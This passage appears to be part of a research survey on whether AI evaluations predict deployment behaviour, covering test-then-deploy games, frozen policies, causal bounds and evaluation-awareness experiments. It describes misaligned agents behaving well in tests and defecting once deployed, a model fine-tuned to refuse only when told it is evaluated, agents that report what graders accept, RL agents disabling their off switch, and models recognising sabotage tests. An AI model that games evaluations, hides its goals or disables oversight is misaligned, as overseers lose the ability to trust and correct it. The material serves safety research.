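### What an evaluator can achieve

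In these calculations, the company's release rule is fixed. Chen and colleagues ask which rule an evaluator should choose and whether the agent would believe that the evaluator will follow it. In their model, a single real task follows the tests. The evaluator gains $G$ if the agent behaves well on that task and loses 1 if it behaves badly. A misaligned agent gains $R$ by behaving badly and loses 1 by behaving well. If the evaluator doesn't release the agent, both get 0.

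A misaligned agent is willing to behave well with probability at most $R/(R+1)$, because beyond that it would rather not be released. If $R \leq 1/G$, the evaluator can't benefit from releasing such an agent and should try to screen it out. The evaluator does best by running as many tests as possible and releasing the agent only if it passes all of them. As the number of tests grows, the chance of releasing a misaligned agent approaches zero.

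If $R > 1/G$, the evaluator does better by releasing a misaligned agent that behaves well often enough than by catching it. Suppose that $G = 1$ and $R = 3$ (numbers chosen here for illustration). A misaligned agent will then behave well up to 75% of the time. If it does so 75% of the time, releasing it is worth $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ to the evaluator, compared with 0 for not releasing it. The evaluator should therefore set a cutoff slightly below 75% and release any agent that behaves well in at least that share of the tests. With many tests, a misaligned agent will behave well just often enough to stay above the cutoff and is almost certain to pass.

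But this works only if the evaluator can commit to the rule. Once the tests are over, an evaluator who benefits from releasing even misaligned agents has no reason to reject one that falls below the cutoff. An agent that foresees this has no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, the evaluator can do no better than if it could identify the aligned agents and released only those. Fox and colleagues show that a game with an absent-minded player may have no Nash equilibrium in which the players randomise separately at each decision, so the proof has to use a modified notion of equilibrium.

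The evaluator could also leave the agent's memory intact and vary the number of tests at random, so that the agent can't be sure whether the next task is a test. With commitment, this works just as well in the long run. Without commitment, tests are useless if their number has a maximum. A misaligned agent that has counted that many tests knows the next task is real and will defect. The evaluator anticipates this, so after the last possible test it releases the agent only if it would have done so without any tests. The same argument then applies one test earlier. Imperfect recall avoids this problem because the agent can't count the tests.

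Chen and colleagues say their scheme applies only if evaluators can simulate a task convincingly and judge whether the agent did it well, and if the agent cares about the task's result only in deployment. They suspect that the most valuable tasks, which tend to involve long-term planning, are often the hardest to simulate and judge. *Friend or Foe* (2025) instead examines how a designer can limit the risk from a possibly misaligned adviser without relying on tests, by controlling what information the adviser has and how much discretion it gets.

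### How far to trust the numbers

Unlike the graphs, the game lets us estimate how strongly a test affects the agent's behaviour and how informative a clean result is. This requires payoffs, which are assumed rather than measured in the coding example. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, describe finding out the players' utilities as a demanding task that every game model requires. It is probably harder when a player may benefit from misrepresenting its preferences.

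In the basic model, though, the missing payoffs matter only when complying is worth almost the same to the agent as not being deployed, and even then the limit on average defects holds. If complying is clearly worse, the evaluator almost certainly catches the agent in testing, and if it is clearly better, the agent complies. The assumptions that the agent follows the same rule in both stages and that the evaluator recognises harm when it occurs are more fragile. If either is false, the limit no longer covers all the damage, however many tests the evaluator runs.

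Kovařík and colleagues similarly warn that the main danger with their own models is treating a result about the model as a result about reality. For example, a reader might conclude that a large enough test set can reduce the harm from a misaligned system to any desired level. They present the models as illustrations and want later ones to include the cost of testing and different kinds of harm, with assumptions based on experiments with current systems.

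More realistic models will also be harder to solve. Tewolde and colleagues note that finding an optimal strategy under imperfect recall is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. In their experiments on test-then-deploy problems, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer did not finish on game trees with more than about 100,000 nodes. Faster methods handled millions of nodes, but guaranteed only to find a strategy that no small change would improve. A real agent might also settle on such a strategy, and an evaluator who assumed optimal play would then predict the wrong behaviour.

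## Whether a trained policy follows the incentives of the deployment diagram

A deployment diagram needs a utility node, but a deployed model usually receives no reward, and its weights no longer change because training is over. On one view, a deployment utility therefore doesn't represent anything real. Training selected the policy because it did well under the training objective, and the model will keep following that policy regardless of which actions would increase utility in deployment. On the opposing view, a capable model can work out which actions would increase utility in deployment and take them without any change to its weights.

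In their paper on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction" when all learning happens before deployment, because the agent then runs a fixed policy and receives no reward. They still use it because the agent acts as if it were optimising its training reward, so incentives based on that reward help to predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as an agent with goals if that predicts its behaviour well.

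But an agent could act as if it were optimising the training reward in two ways. Suppose the agent in the monitor example trained under the strict monitor, which flags 90% of shortcuts, and now faces the lenient one, which flags 10%. It works honestly if it acts as if the old flag rate still applied, but takes the shortcut if it applies the same payoffs to the new rate. The reward is the same in both cases, so much of the dispute is about which environment the policy fits. For supervised learning, Everitt and colleagues assume the policy fits the training environment.

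### Changes before and after the policy is fixed

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* distinguishes between pre-policy and post-policy changes, which makes the dispute more exact. A pre-policy change alters the model before one solves for the best policy, while a post-policy change alters it afterwards and keeps the old policy.

In the monitor example, the two orders give different results when the flag rate drops from 90% to 10%:

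- **Post-policy drop:** the agent's policy is the best one for the strict monitor, so it stays honest and earns 0.2, although the shortcut would now earn 0.8.
- **Pre-policy drop:** the agent's policy is the best one for the lenient monitor, so it takes the shortcut and earns 0.8.

Likewise, if the policy is formed under the lenient monitor and the monitor becomes strict only afterwards, the agent keeps taking the shortcut and loses 0.8 per task on average.

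The paper's example is a job market. Workers are equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm's automated hiring system sees only whether they went to university. Getting a job raises a worker's utility by 5, while going to university reduces it by 1 for a hard-working worker and 2 for a lazy one. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the system rejects anyone who did. Now suppose a lottery sends half of the workers to university. If the hiring system keeps its old policy, those workers lose 1.5 on average and the rest gain 5, for an overall average of 1.75. If the firm knows about the lottery before it sets the policy, it does best by hiring everyone, because a degree no longer indicates whether a worker is hard-working. Workers then average 4.25.

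The paper represents both kinds of change in one graph by giving every variable a second node for its mechanism, the function or probabilities that determine the variable's value. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. An arrow from the monitor's mechanism to the policy means the best policy depends on how the monitor works. The agent can adapt to a change in a mechanism, but not to a change made directly to a variable after the policy is fixed.

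### What a frozen policy can respond to

A policy with fixed weights can still change its behaviour in response to what the agent observes. If the agent can read the monitor's settings, its rule might be to work honestly when the flag rate is above 0.4 and take the shortcut otherwise. It would then switch to the shortcut without retraining once the rate fell to 0.4 or below. In the diagram, the flag rate is an ordinary observation, and the agent may have a response incentive on it.

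In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's classification of agents by how they adapt: through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They put language models in the last and most advanced group, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt. They also suggest measuring how quickly an agent adapts. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur.

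Training's choice of weights is separate from the model's choice of a plan, which the model makes after reading its context. If the model learns in deployment that the monitor is lenient, the change is post-policy for the choice of weights but pre-policy for the choice of plan. The argument from frozen weights is therefore decisive only for changes the model cannot detect.

Still, a model that can detect a change may not act on it. If every monitor in training flagged 90% of shortcuts, an agent that always works honestly would earn the same reward as one that works honestly only when the flag rate is above 40%. Training rewards alone can't favour either rule, but the two rules lead to opposite behaviour under the lenient monitor.

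*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same point about goals, using a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and pleasing a reward model. Agents with several different motivations could earn the maximum reward in training. An agent that wants reward itself would probably keep following local rewards in deployment. An agent with a long-term goal might earn reward only so that it gets deployed, and then try to gain power. An agent could also have a patchwork of narrower motivations that together fit the training tasks, and its behaviour in deployment would depend on what those motivations were.

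Developers could try to separate some of these motivations by credibly offering a high reward for a harmful action. An agent that wants reward would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency away, while an agent that wants influence in deployment would refuse so as not to expose itself. The follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations, though reflection could turn out to be the main influence on them.

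There is some evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes will earn reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise 87% of the time when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers instilled these beliefs by fine-tuning the model on documents, which changed its weights, but not through reward.

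The dispute also changes if a model keeps learning after release, because deployment conditions then shape later versions of the policy. The evaluator then has to specify which point in deployment the diagram describes.

### Learning algorithms that ignore part of their environment

A policy may not fit even its training environment, as the earlier contrast between Q-learning and evolutionary strategies showed. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compared more algorithms on tasks in which a supervisor can override the agent. In one experiment, an agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing it honestly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 1 more in either place. But if the agent chose reality, the supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited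 the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent got −3.

Each of four algorithms produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. In 10% of episodes, the environment sent the agent to the place it had not chosen, and the rewards below exclude those episodes.

| Algorithm | Chosen place | Policy in simulation | Policy in reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
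| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but it avoids going there | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete honestly | Exploit | 3 |

Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions actually taken, so its value estimates account for later interventions by the supervisor, but not for a possible override of the current action.

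Langlois and Everitt conclude that policies reflect the assumptions built into the learning algorithm, not how the world works. The evaluator therefore has to draw the environment as the algorithm treats it. For Q-learning, this means leaving out the supervisor's overrides, even though they happened throughout training.

The policy from evolution strategies also shows that a frozen policy can behave well in tests and badly in reality. It did so without reasoning at run time, because both situations were part of its training. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents are preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. But because these two algorithms ignore overrides, in another environment they learned to drink whisky that made their later actions partly random. The two algorithms that avoided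 the whisky also learned to disable their off switch.

### Testing whether the model adapts

Evaluators can test experimentally whether a deployed model adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

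In their main example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7.$$

If the cheese is now on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that keeps going right finds it only 30% of the time. A mouse that learns about the change goes left and finds it 70% of the time. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of change by imagining that the mouse repeats the task many times. The mouse can adapt to a change that applies in every episode, but not to one that applies in a single episode after it has finished learning.

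By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, since it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy no longer changes after training.

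If a language model can learn from its context, an evaluator can run the experiment on the model itself. The evaluator keeps the weights fixed, changes what the model's actions lead to, makes the change discoverable, and checks whether the model's behaviour shifts. If it shifts towards the actions that are now better, the deployment diagram is a reasonable model of the system. If it doesn't, the training diagram may better predict the model's behaviour. But a failure to adapt is weak evidence unless the change was large enough to alter which action is best.

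Such experiments can also help identify the agent's goal, which was an assumption in the comparison of the two diagrams. Suppose a coding agent changes how it works when the scoring rule changes. The evaluator could then make the release decision independent of the score and tell the agent. If the agent stops responding to changes in the scoring rule, it probably cared about the score only as a way to get released. Kenton and colleagues prove that a systematic version of this method recovers the correct diagram, but only under strong assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes.

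They also warn that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only if no mechanism other than the agents' policies depends on another mechanism. This condition could fail if operators relax the monitor because an agent did well in tests. The deployment flag rate would then depend on the agent's policy, and the evaluator would have to model the operators as decision-makers too.

### Choosing which differences to compare

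Evaluation and deployment usually differ in several ways, and the agent may know about only some of them. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows for this. It proves that any causal change to a game can be built from four primitive changes, and that each agent can know about any subset of the changes. Earlier work on causal games assumed that either every agent could adapt to a change or none could.

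| Primitive change | Example of a difference in deployment |
|---|---|
| Fix a variable | Every task now comes from one customer |
| Fix a mechanism | The monitor's flag rate is now 10% |
| Add a variable | The server now holds customers' files |
| Remove a variable | There is no longer a test score |

Adding or removing an arrow counts as fixing the variable it points to, with a different set of parents.

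To predict the outcome, one first applies the changes the agent knows about and solves for its policy, then holds that policy fixed and applies the remaining changes. This is the ordinary pre-policy calculation if the agent knows about all the changes, and the post-policy calculation if it knows about none.

An agent may also believe in a change that never happened. Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which Alice and Bob each get two years in jail if both defect and one year if both cooperate. A lone defector goes free and the other prisoner gets five years. Someone tells only Alice that both will go free if they both cooperate. She now has a reason to cooperate if she expects Bob to, but Bob still defects. If she cooperates half the time, their combined sentence averages 4.5 years, up from 4 when both always defect. The result is the same whether or not the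 offer was real, because they never both cooperate.

This suggests a practical rule for the evaluator:

1. List the differences between evaluation and deployment.
2. Mark those that the agent could have known about when its behaviour was formed, or can infer at run time.
3. Compare the incentives with only the marked differences in place.

If the agent holds false beliefs about deployment, the comparison should include those beliefs too. The unmarked differences don't affect the agent's choice, but they can affect the harm it causes. For example, the agent might delete customers' files without knowing that they are real.

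The agent will often be unsure whether a change has happened. In the monitor example, let $w$ be the probability it gives to facing the lenient monitor. It then expects a flag rate of $0.9 - 0.8w$, and the shortcut becomes the better choice when this rate falls below 0.4, that is, when $w > 0.625$. An optimal agent that only vaguely suspects the monitor is weaker in deployment would therefore not change its behaviour.

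The second step is hardest when the agent is a language model, because its training data may describe a company's monitoring practices, or it may be able to infer them from small details. An evaluator who can't tell whether the model has information about a difference can make the comparison both with and without that difference. The uncertainty matters only if the two comparisons give different results.

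## What behaviour in tests can reveal about behaviour in deployment

So far, we have assumed that the agent understands the monitor as its designers do. It believes that a flag causes a loss of 2, so a more lenient monitor makes the shortcut more attractive. But an agent with a different belief (invented, like the rest of the example) would produce the same test results. Suppose the agent thinks that 90% of shortcuts break something, and that the breakage both triggers the flag and causes the loss of 2. This agent also expects the monitor to flag 90% of shortcuts, and it also works honestly in the test.

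The two beliefs lead to different behaviour once somebody turns the monitor off and tells the agent. An agent that attributes the loss to the flag now expects 1 from the shortcut and takes it. An agent that attributes the loss to the breakage expects $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$ and keeps working honestly.

An agent acts on its own model of what causes what. If that model differs from the diagram its designers drew, the evaluator's comparison of incentives may be correct and still predict the wrong behaviour.

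### Two models that fit the same tests

Bellot and colleagues ask how much an evaluator can infer about such an agent from its behaviour. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility $Y$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that it acts as if guided by an internal causal model. They make no claim about how the system actually computes its decisions. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match what happens in the test environment:

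$$\hat{P}_d(\mathbf{V}) = P_d(\mathbf{V}) \quad \text{for every decision } d.$$

Here $\mathbf{V}$ stands for all the variables in the model, and the hat marks the agent's beliefs. After a shift $\sigma$, the agent's choice between two decisions depends on its preference gap, which is the difference in the utility it expects from them in a situation $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\Delta_{d > d^*} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid do(\sigma, d), \mathbf{c}] - \hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid do(\sigma, d^*), \mathbf{c}].$$

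If the gap is positive under every internal model that fits the evidence, the agent will not choose $d^*$.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient either recovers ($Y=1$) or doesn't, and blood pressure $Z$ takes one of two values. There are five equally common types of patient, and only types 1 and 4 have $Z=1$ in the test population. The developers then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets $Z=1$ for everyone. The table shows two internal models the system might have.

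| | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In the tests, under both models | Types 3 and 4 (40%) | Types 1, 2 and 4 (60%) |
| With the second drug, model A | Type 4 (20%) | Types 1, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) |
| With the second drug, model B | Types 2, 3, 4 and 5 (80%) | Types 1 and 4 (40%) |

The models agree on every patient in the tests, so no amount of test data can distinguish them. But with the second drug, model A recommends treatment 1 and model B recommends treatment 0.

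We can work out how far apart such models can be. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients and had $Z=1$ anyway. Both recover with treatment 1, but only type 4 recovers with treatment 0. The other 60% never had $Z=1$ in the tests, so the agent could believe anything about how they would respond. It must therefore expect a recovery rate between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The lowest possible preference gaps are

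$$\min \Delta_{1>0} = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4, \qquad \min \Delta_{0>1} = 0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8.$$

The evaluator could rule out treatment 0 only if the first number were positive, and treatment 1 only if the second number were positive. Both are negative, so the agent might choose either treatment. The tests still provide some information, since without them both minimums would be −1.

### When tests can rule out a decision

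The first theorem in the paper generalises this calculation to any intervention that fixes variables $\mathbf{Z}$ at known values $\mathbf{z}$. If the agent has no further information about its situation, the evaluator can rule out $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(\mathbf{z})\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid \mathbf{z}] \;-\; \Big(P_{d^*}(\mathbf{z})\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y \mid \mathbf{z}] + 1 - P_{d^*}(\mathbf{z})\Big) > 0.$$

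The first term is the worst the agent could expect from $d$, and the bracket is the best it could expect from $d^*$. (The full version divides each by a further term, because the intervention may also change how often the agent meets a given situation.)

The condition becomes simpler if the agent's decision does not affect $\mathbf{Z}$. Let $p$ be the share of tests in which $\mathbf{Z}$ already has its new value, and let $a$ be the advantage of $d$ over $d^*$ in those tests. The evaluator can rule out $d^*$ if $pa > 1-p$. In the medical example, $a = 0.5$ and $p = 0.4$, so the condition fails. With the same recovery rates, it would hold if more than two thirds of the test patients had $Z=1$. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, the evaluator can never rule out a decision this way if the new value occurs in half of the tests or fewer.

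These bounds depend on the outcomes of each decision, not on how often the agent chose it. The evaluator therefore needs data on decisions that a well-behaved agent would rarely make. In the monitor example, honest work is worth 0.2 whether or not the monitor is on. In the test data, 10% of shortcuts are unflagged and worth 1 each. The other 90% could be worth anything from −1 to 1 without the monitor, so the agent's gap between shortcut and honest work lies between −1.0 and 0.8. The two beliefs at the start of this section give these two extremes.

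Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that the mechanism behind $\mathbf{Z}$ has changed, but not how, the preference gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, whatever the test data. The agent's choices in deployment then can't be predicted from the tests. In the medical example, the agent might believe that every patient's blood pressure has flipped to the value it did not have in the tests, so the agent could expect any outcome from either treatment. Similarly, an evaluator can't predict an agent's response from its test record alone if the agent knows only that "monitoring is different in production".

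The agent is somewhat more predictable if it also knows how common the new values are. Suppose the medical AI moves to an older population and knows that 90% of patients there have $Z=1$, but not why. For patients with $Z=1$, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is then at least −0.55, while the corresponding bound for treatment 0 is still −1. These bounds may be looser than necessary, unlike the earlier ones, which some internal model reaches.

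Evaluators can also narrow the range by varying the relevant conditions during testing. Suppose deployment changes two variables, and both have their deployment values in only 30% of ordinary tests, which is too few to rule anything out. If the evaluator sets the first variable to its deployment value and the second then matches in 80% of tests, an advantage of more than $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ is enough to rule something out. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such environments never widens the range. But the agent's beliefs must also match the new environments, so it isn't enough for only the evaluator to know the results.

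### Rough beliefs, proxy goals and causal structure

Real agents will not meet these assumptions exactly, so the paper relaxes them one at a time. One version allows the agent's beliefs to differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation distance. Bellot and colleagues sampled many such beliefs and found minimum gaps of −0.55 for treatment 1 and −0.88 for treatment 0. Sampling can miss the worst case, and a direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9, because the agent can be wrong by 0.1 about each treatment.

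Another version allows the agent to have a proxy goal. For example, it may have learned its own measure of health, $Y^*$, which counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy. In the worst case for treatment 1, the agent counts only a fraction $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ of patients as healthy under treatment 1 and all patients as healthy under treatment 0. The gap is then $0.36 - 1 = -0.64$. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives $0.18 - 1 = -0.82$. If the evaluator knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both bounds fall to −1.

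| What the evaluator assumes | Lowest gap, treatment 1 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs match the tests exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs are within 0.1 (sampled) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The goal is a 90% proxy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The agent knows only that $Z=1$ is now 90% common | −0.55 | −1 |
| The agent knows only that something changed | −1 | −1 |

An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. The evaluator can then rule out a decision only if another decision is better by more than some margin $\lambda$.

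Assumptions about causal structure tighten the bounds instead. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove, without giving figures, that the bounds are tighter if the evaluator knows that nothing hidden influences both blood pressure and recovery within each group defined by some observed variable. The strongest version of the assumption is that there is no hidden common cause at all. In the medical example, recovery rates among test patients with $Z=1$ would then apply to everybody, at 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0, so the agent would choose treatment 1. In the monitor example, the same assumption rules out the belief about breakage. The evaluator can draw these conclusions only if the agent shares the assumption, because the agent's choice depends on its own beliefs.

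The regime itself, evaluation or deployment, is especially hard to vary in testing. The bounds approach −1 as the share of tests in which a variable takes a given value approaches zero, and no test is real deployment. If the agent can tell the regimes apart and might believe that the regime affects anything at all, its test record does not constrain its choices in deployment. The evaluator needs either tests that the agent mistakes for deployment or good reason to think the agent believes the regime acts only through variables the tests have covered.

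### Policies that match in every test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by assuming much less about the agent. The paper uses the term "normative indistinguishability" for cases where agents with different aims or values would produce exactly the same distribution of test results. Its theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the agent's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
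2. The agent's behaviour can depend on information about whether it is in a test.
3. There are two possible agents that behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently elsewhere.

No test of this kind can distinguish the two agents, because if they have the same probability of choosing each action throughout the tests, they also have the same probability of producing any given test record.

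The theorem follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which already supposes that there are two agents the tests can't separate. The second assumption isn't strictly necessary, because two agents could also differ on an ordinary task that nobody tested. It matters in practice because adding tests doesn't help if the agent recognises them. The theorem shows only that the test record can't rule out the badly behaved agent, not that this agent is likely.

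A simulated example shows how much failure rates can differ between tests and deployment. An agent crosses a grid with deadly lava, and visible guardrails surround the bridge in every test but in only half of deployment cases. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes in each regime, the first agent failed in 0.009% of tests and 0.024% of deployment cases, and the second failed in 0.008% of tests and 48.4% of deployment cases. Here the evaluator could have found the problem by removing the guardrails in some tests, and this kind of variation tightens the bounds of Bellot and colleagues.

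Santos-Grueiro also showed that such agents can exist by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output the label "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. It produced only these labels, not answers to requests. On new prompts with the same announcements as in training, it chose the right label every time. A model that always output "refuse" would have given the same outputs on the evaluation prompts.

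The switch mostly failed when Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the announcements. The model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%), and two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. Of the 960 valid labels, 959 were "refuse", including all but one of those for deployment. So the model had learned to react to particular wording and did not recognise evaluation in general. Santos-Grueiro interprets the fall from 100% to 15.9% as uncertainty about which policy the model will select, but most of the fall came from missing labels.

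The experiment supports the claim that ordinary fine-tuning can create a switch of this kind in a small model. Santos-Grueiro presents it only as an existence proof, but also argues that a preference for simple solutions won't reliably prevent such policies, because the switch was so easy to train. That seems too strong. The training data rewarded the switch directly, so the result doesn't show how often a model would develop one when nobody was trying to create it.

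### Recovering an agent's model from its choices

These arguments put few limits on how an agent behaves outside the tests, but an agent that does well in many different environments is more constrained. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distributional shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, and that an optimal agent's model is exact. The proof also shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices.

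The method looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. The following version, with invented numbers, uses the payoffs from the monitor example. The monitor is either on or off before the agent starts, and when on, it flags every shortcut. We want to find $m$, the probability that the agent gives to the monitor normally being on. We tell the agent that we will switch the monitor off with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise leave it alone. The shortcut is then worth $1 - 2m(1-\alpha)$ and honest work 0.2, so the agent is indifferent when

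$$1 - 2m(1-\alpha) = 0.2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m = \frac{0.4}{1-\alpha}.$$

If the agent switches from honest work to the shortcut at $\alpha = 0.5$, it believes that the monitor is normally on 80% of the time. Two tests alone can only narrow this belief to a range. If the agent works honestly at $\alpha = 0.4$ and takes the shortcut at $\alpha = 0.6$, it must believe that $m$ is between 67% and 100%. Richens and Everitt repeat this kind of comparison across many interventions to recover the arrows and the probabilities.

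Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out what the theorem requires. An evaluator who wanted to use it would need a test programme in which:

- the tests intervene on each variable that matters to the agent's utility, and sometimes hide the agent's observations;
- the agent knows which intervention is in force;
- the agent loses at most a small amount of expected utility, $\delta$, compared with the best policy under every one of these interventions;
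- the evaluator knows the agent's utility.

The error in the recovered model is zero when $\delta = 0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The theorem also requires the best decision to depend on the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well everywhere without knowing anything about it. It holds for almost all diagrams and assumes unlimited, exact information about the agent's policy. Levine lists the number of experiments needed in practice as an open problem.

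The theorem also requires that the agent's decision affect its utility only directly, not through other variables, which severely limits the theorem's use here. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive only if its decision affects its utility through some other variable. The theorem therefore leaves out the cases where an agent has reason to control its environment, including the original monitor example, in which the decision affects the flag. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Ceriscioli and Mohan have partly extended the result to such cases. Levine also describes a later theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that pursue goals with many steps. From such an agent's policy, one can recover how its actions change the environment, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for goals with $n$ steps.

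Knowing the agent's utility is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose each flag lowers the utility of the agent in the example above by 4, twice as much as we assumed. The same switch at $\alpha = 0.5$ would then mean that it puts $m$ at 40%, not 80%. As Levine explains, the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals, and without further assumptions no experiment on behaviour alone can separate them. An agent that wanted to hide its goal could also choose as if it had another one. So Richens and Everitt's theorem is only a partial answer to Santos-Grueiro. It can narrow down what a competent agent believes, but the two agents that behave identically in tests may still differ in what they want.

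### Honest answers and answers the evaluator would accept

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a related result about goals. The paper considers whether an agent trained to answer questions will honestly report what it believes, even about things its developers can't check. In one example, an agent learns from human engineers' feedback to judge whether code is correct. The developers then want it to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineers to notice.

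Training could produce an honest agent, which gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, or an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would consider true. If the engineers make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, the simulator earns more reward than the honest agent. The paper proves that in that case, under conditions like those of Richens and Everitt, every agent that fully adapts to the training objective is a simulator.

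Perfect feedback in training does not solve the problem. Let $Y$ be the truth, $E$ the evaluator's verdict and $D$ the agent's answer. One possible goal rewards answering with the most probable value of $Y$, and the other rewards matching the verdict, $D = E$. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, both goals have the same optimal policies there. The optimal answers differ in cases where the evaluator would be wrong. According to the theorem, if such cases exist outside training and the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, the method may produce the simulator, which has the second goal.

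The word "may" means that this result, like Santos-Grueiro's theorem, rules out a guarantee of success but leaves success possible. It applies only when the training method favours neither of the two agents, so it would not cover a method that favoured honest agents for some other reason, perhaps by using information about the model's internals.

If graders score only answers they can judge correctly, an honest agent and an evaluation simulator will get the same marks in a test. To distinguish them, an evaluator could plant faults in the code that the usual graders would miss and see whether the agent reports them. This works as long as the agent expects the usual graders. A simulator that suspects somebody knows about the planted faults will report them too.

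## What experiments show about whether models respond to being tested

A diagram can show that an agent would benefit from recognising a test, but it takes experiments to find out whether present models recognise tests and behave differently when they do. The experiments are easier to sort if we add the model's belief $B$ about whether it is in a test to the merged diagram's path from regime to cue to decision, giving $R \to C \to B \to D$. The belief is normally part of the policy and has no node of its own, but researchers can ask a model about it or look for signs of it in the model's activations.

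Other experiments keep the regime fixed and change what the model gains from an action. They test whether the policy depends on the mechanisms behind the utility. An arrow representing this kind of dependence distinguishes a pre-policy change from a post-policy one.

### From the regime to the model's belief

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested models in a simulated workplace built on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's commands. The tests included reruns of real coding tasks and invented scenarios in which a model helping with AI safety research had a chance to sabotage the work.

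The researchers then showed three Claude models pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from an evaluation. When the evaluation transcript was a rerun of an ordinary task, two models did worse than chance, and the third, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more reliably, although these ran in the same simulation, and often gave as their reason that the situation was unusually sensitive. So the researchers had removed most of the cues in the environment, but models could still recognise an evaluation from the task itself.

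The near-chance result is more convincing because the two Opus models had a cue that an agent inside a single task would not have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real transcripts, while each model judged evaluation transcripts that it had produced itself. The Opus models could therefore have used the difference in writing style to tell real transcripts from evaluation ones, but they still did poorly.

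The researchers argue that a test can remain informative even if the task reveals that it is a test. A model that suspects a test whenever somebody asks it to reduce another model's self-preservation will also suspect one when a real researcher asks. In the merged diagram, this is the harmless path through the task. The argument would fail if the real request came with evidence that it was real, such as months of project history that the test lacked.

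Identifying a test when asked is different from raising the possibility unprompted. Across the invented scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. Models that mentioned the possibility did not necessarily act on it, and many went on to treat the scenario as real.

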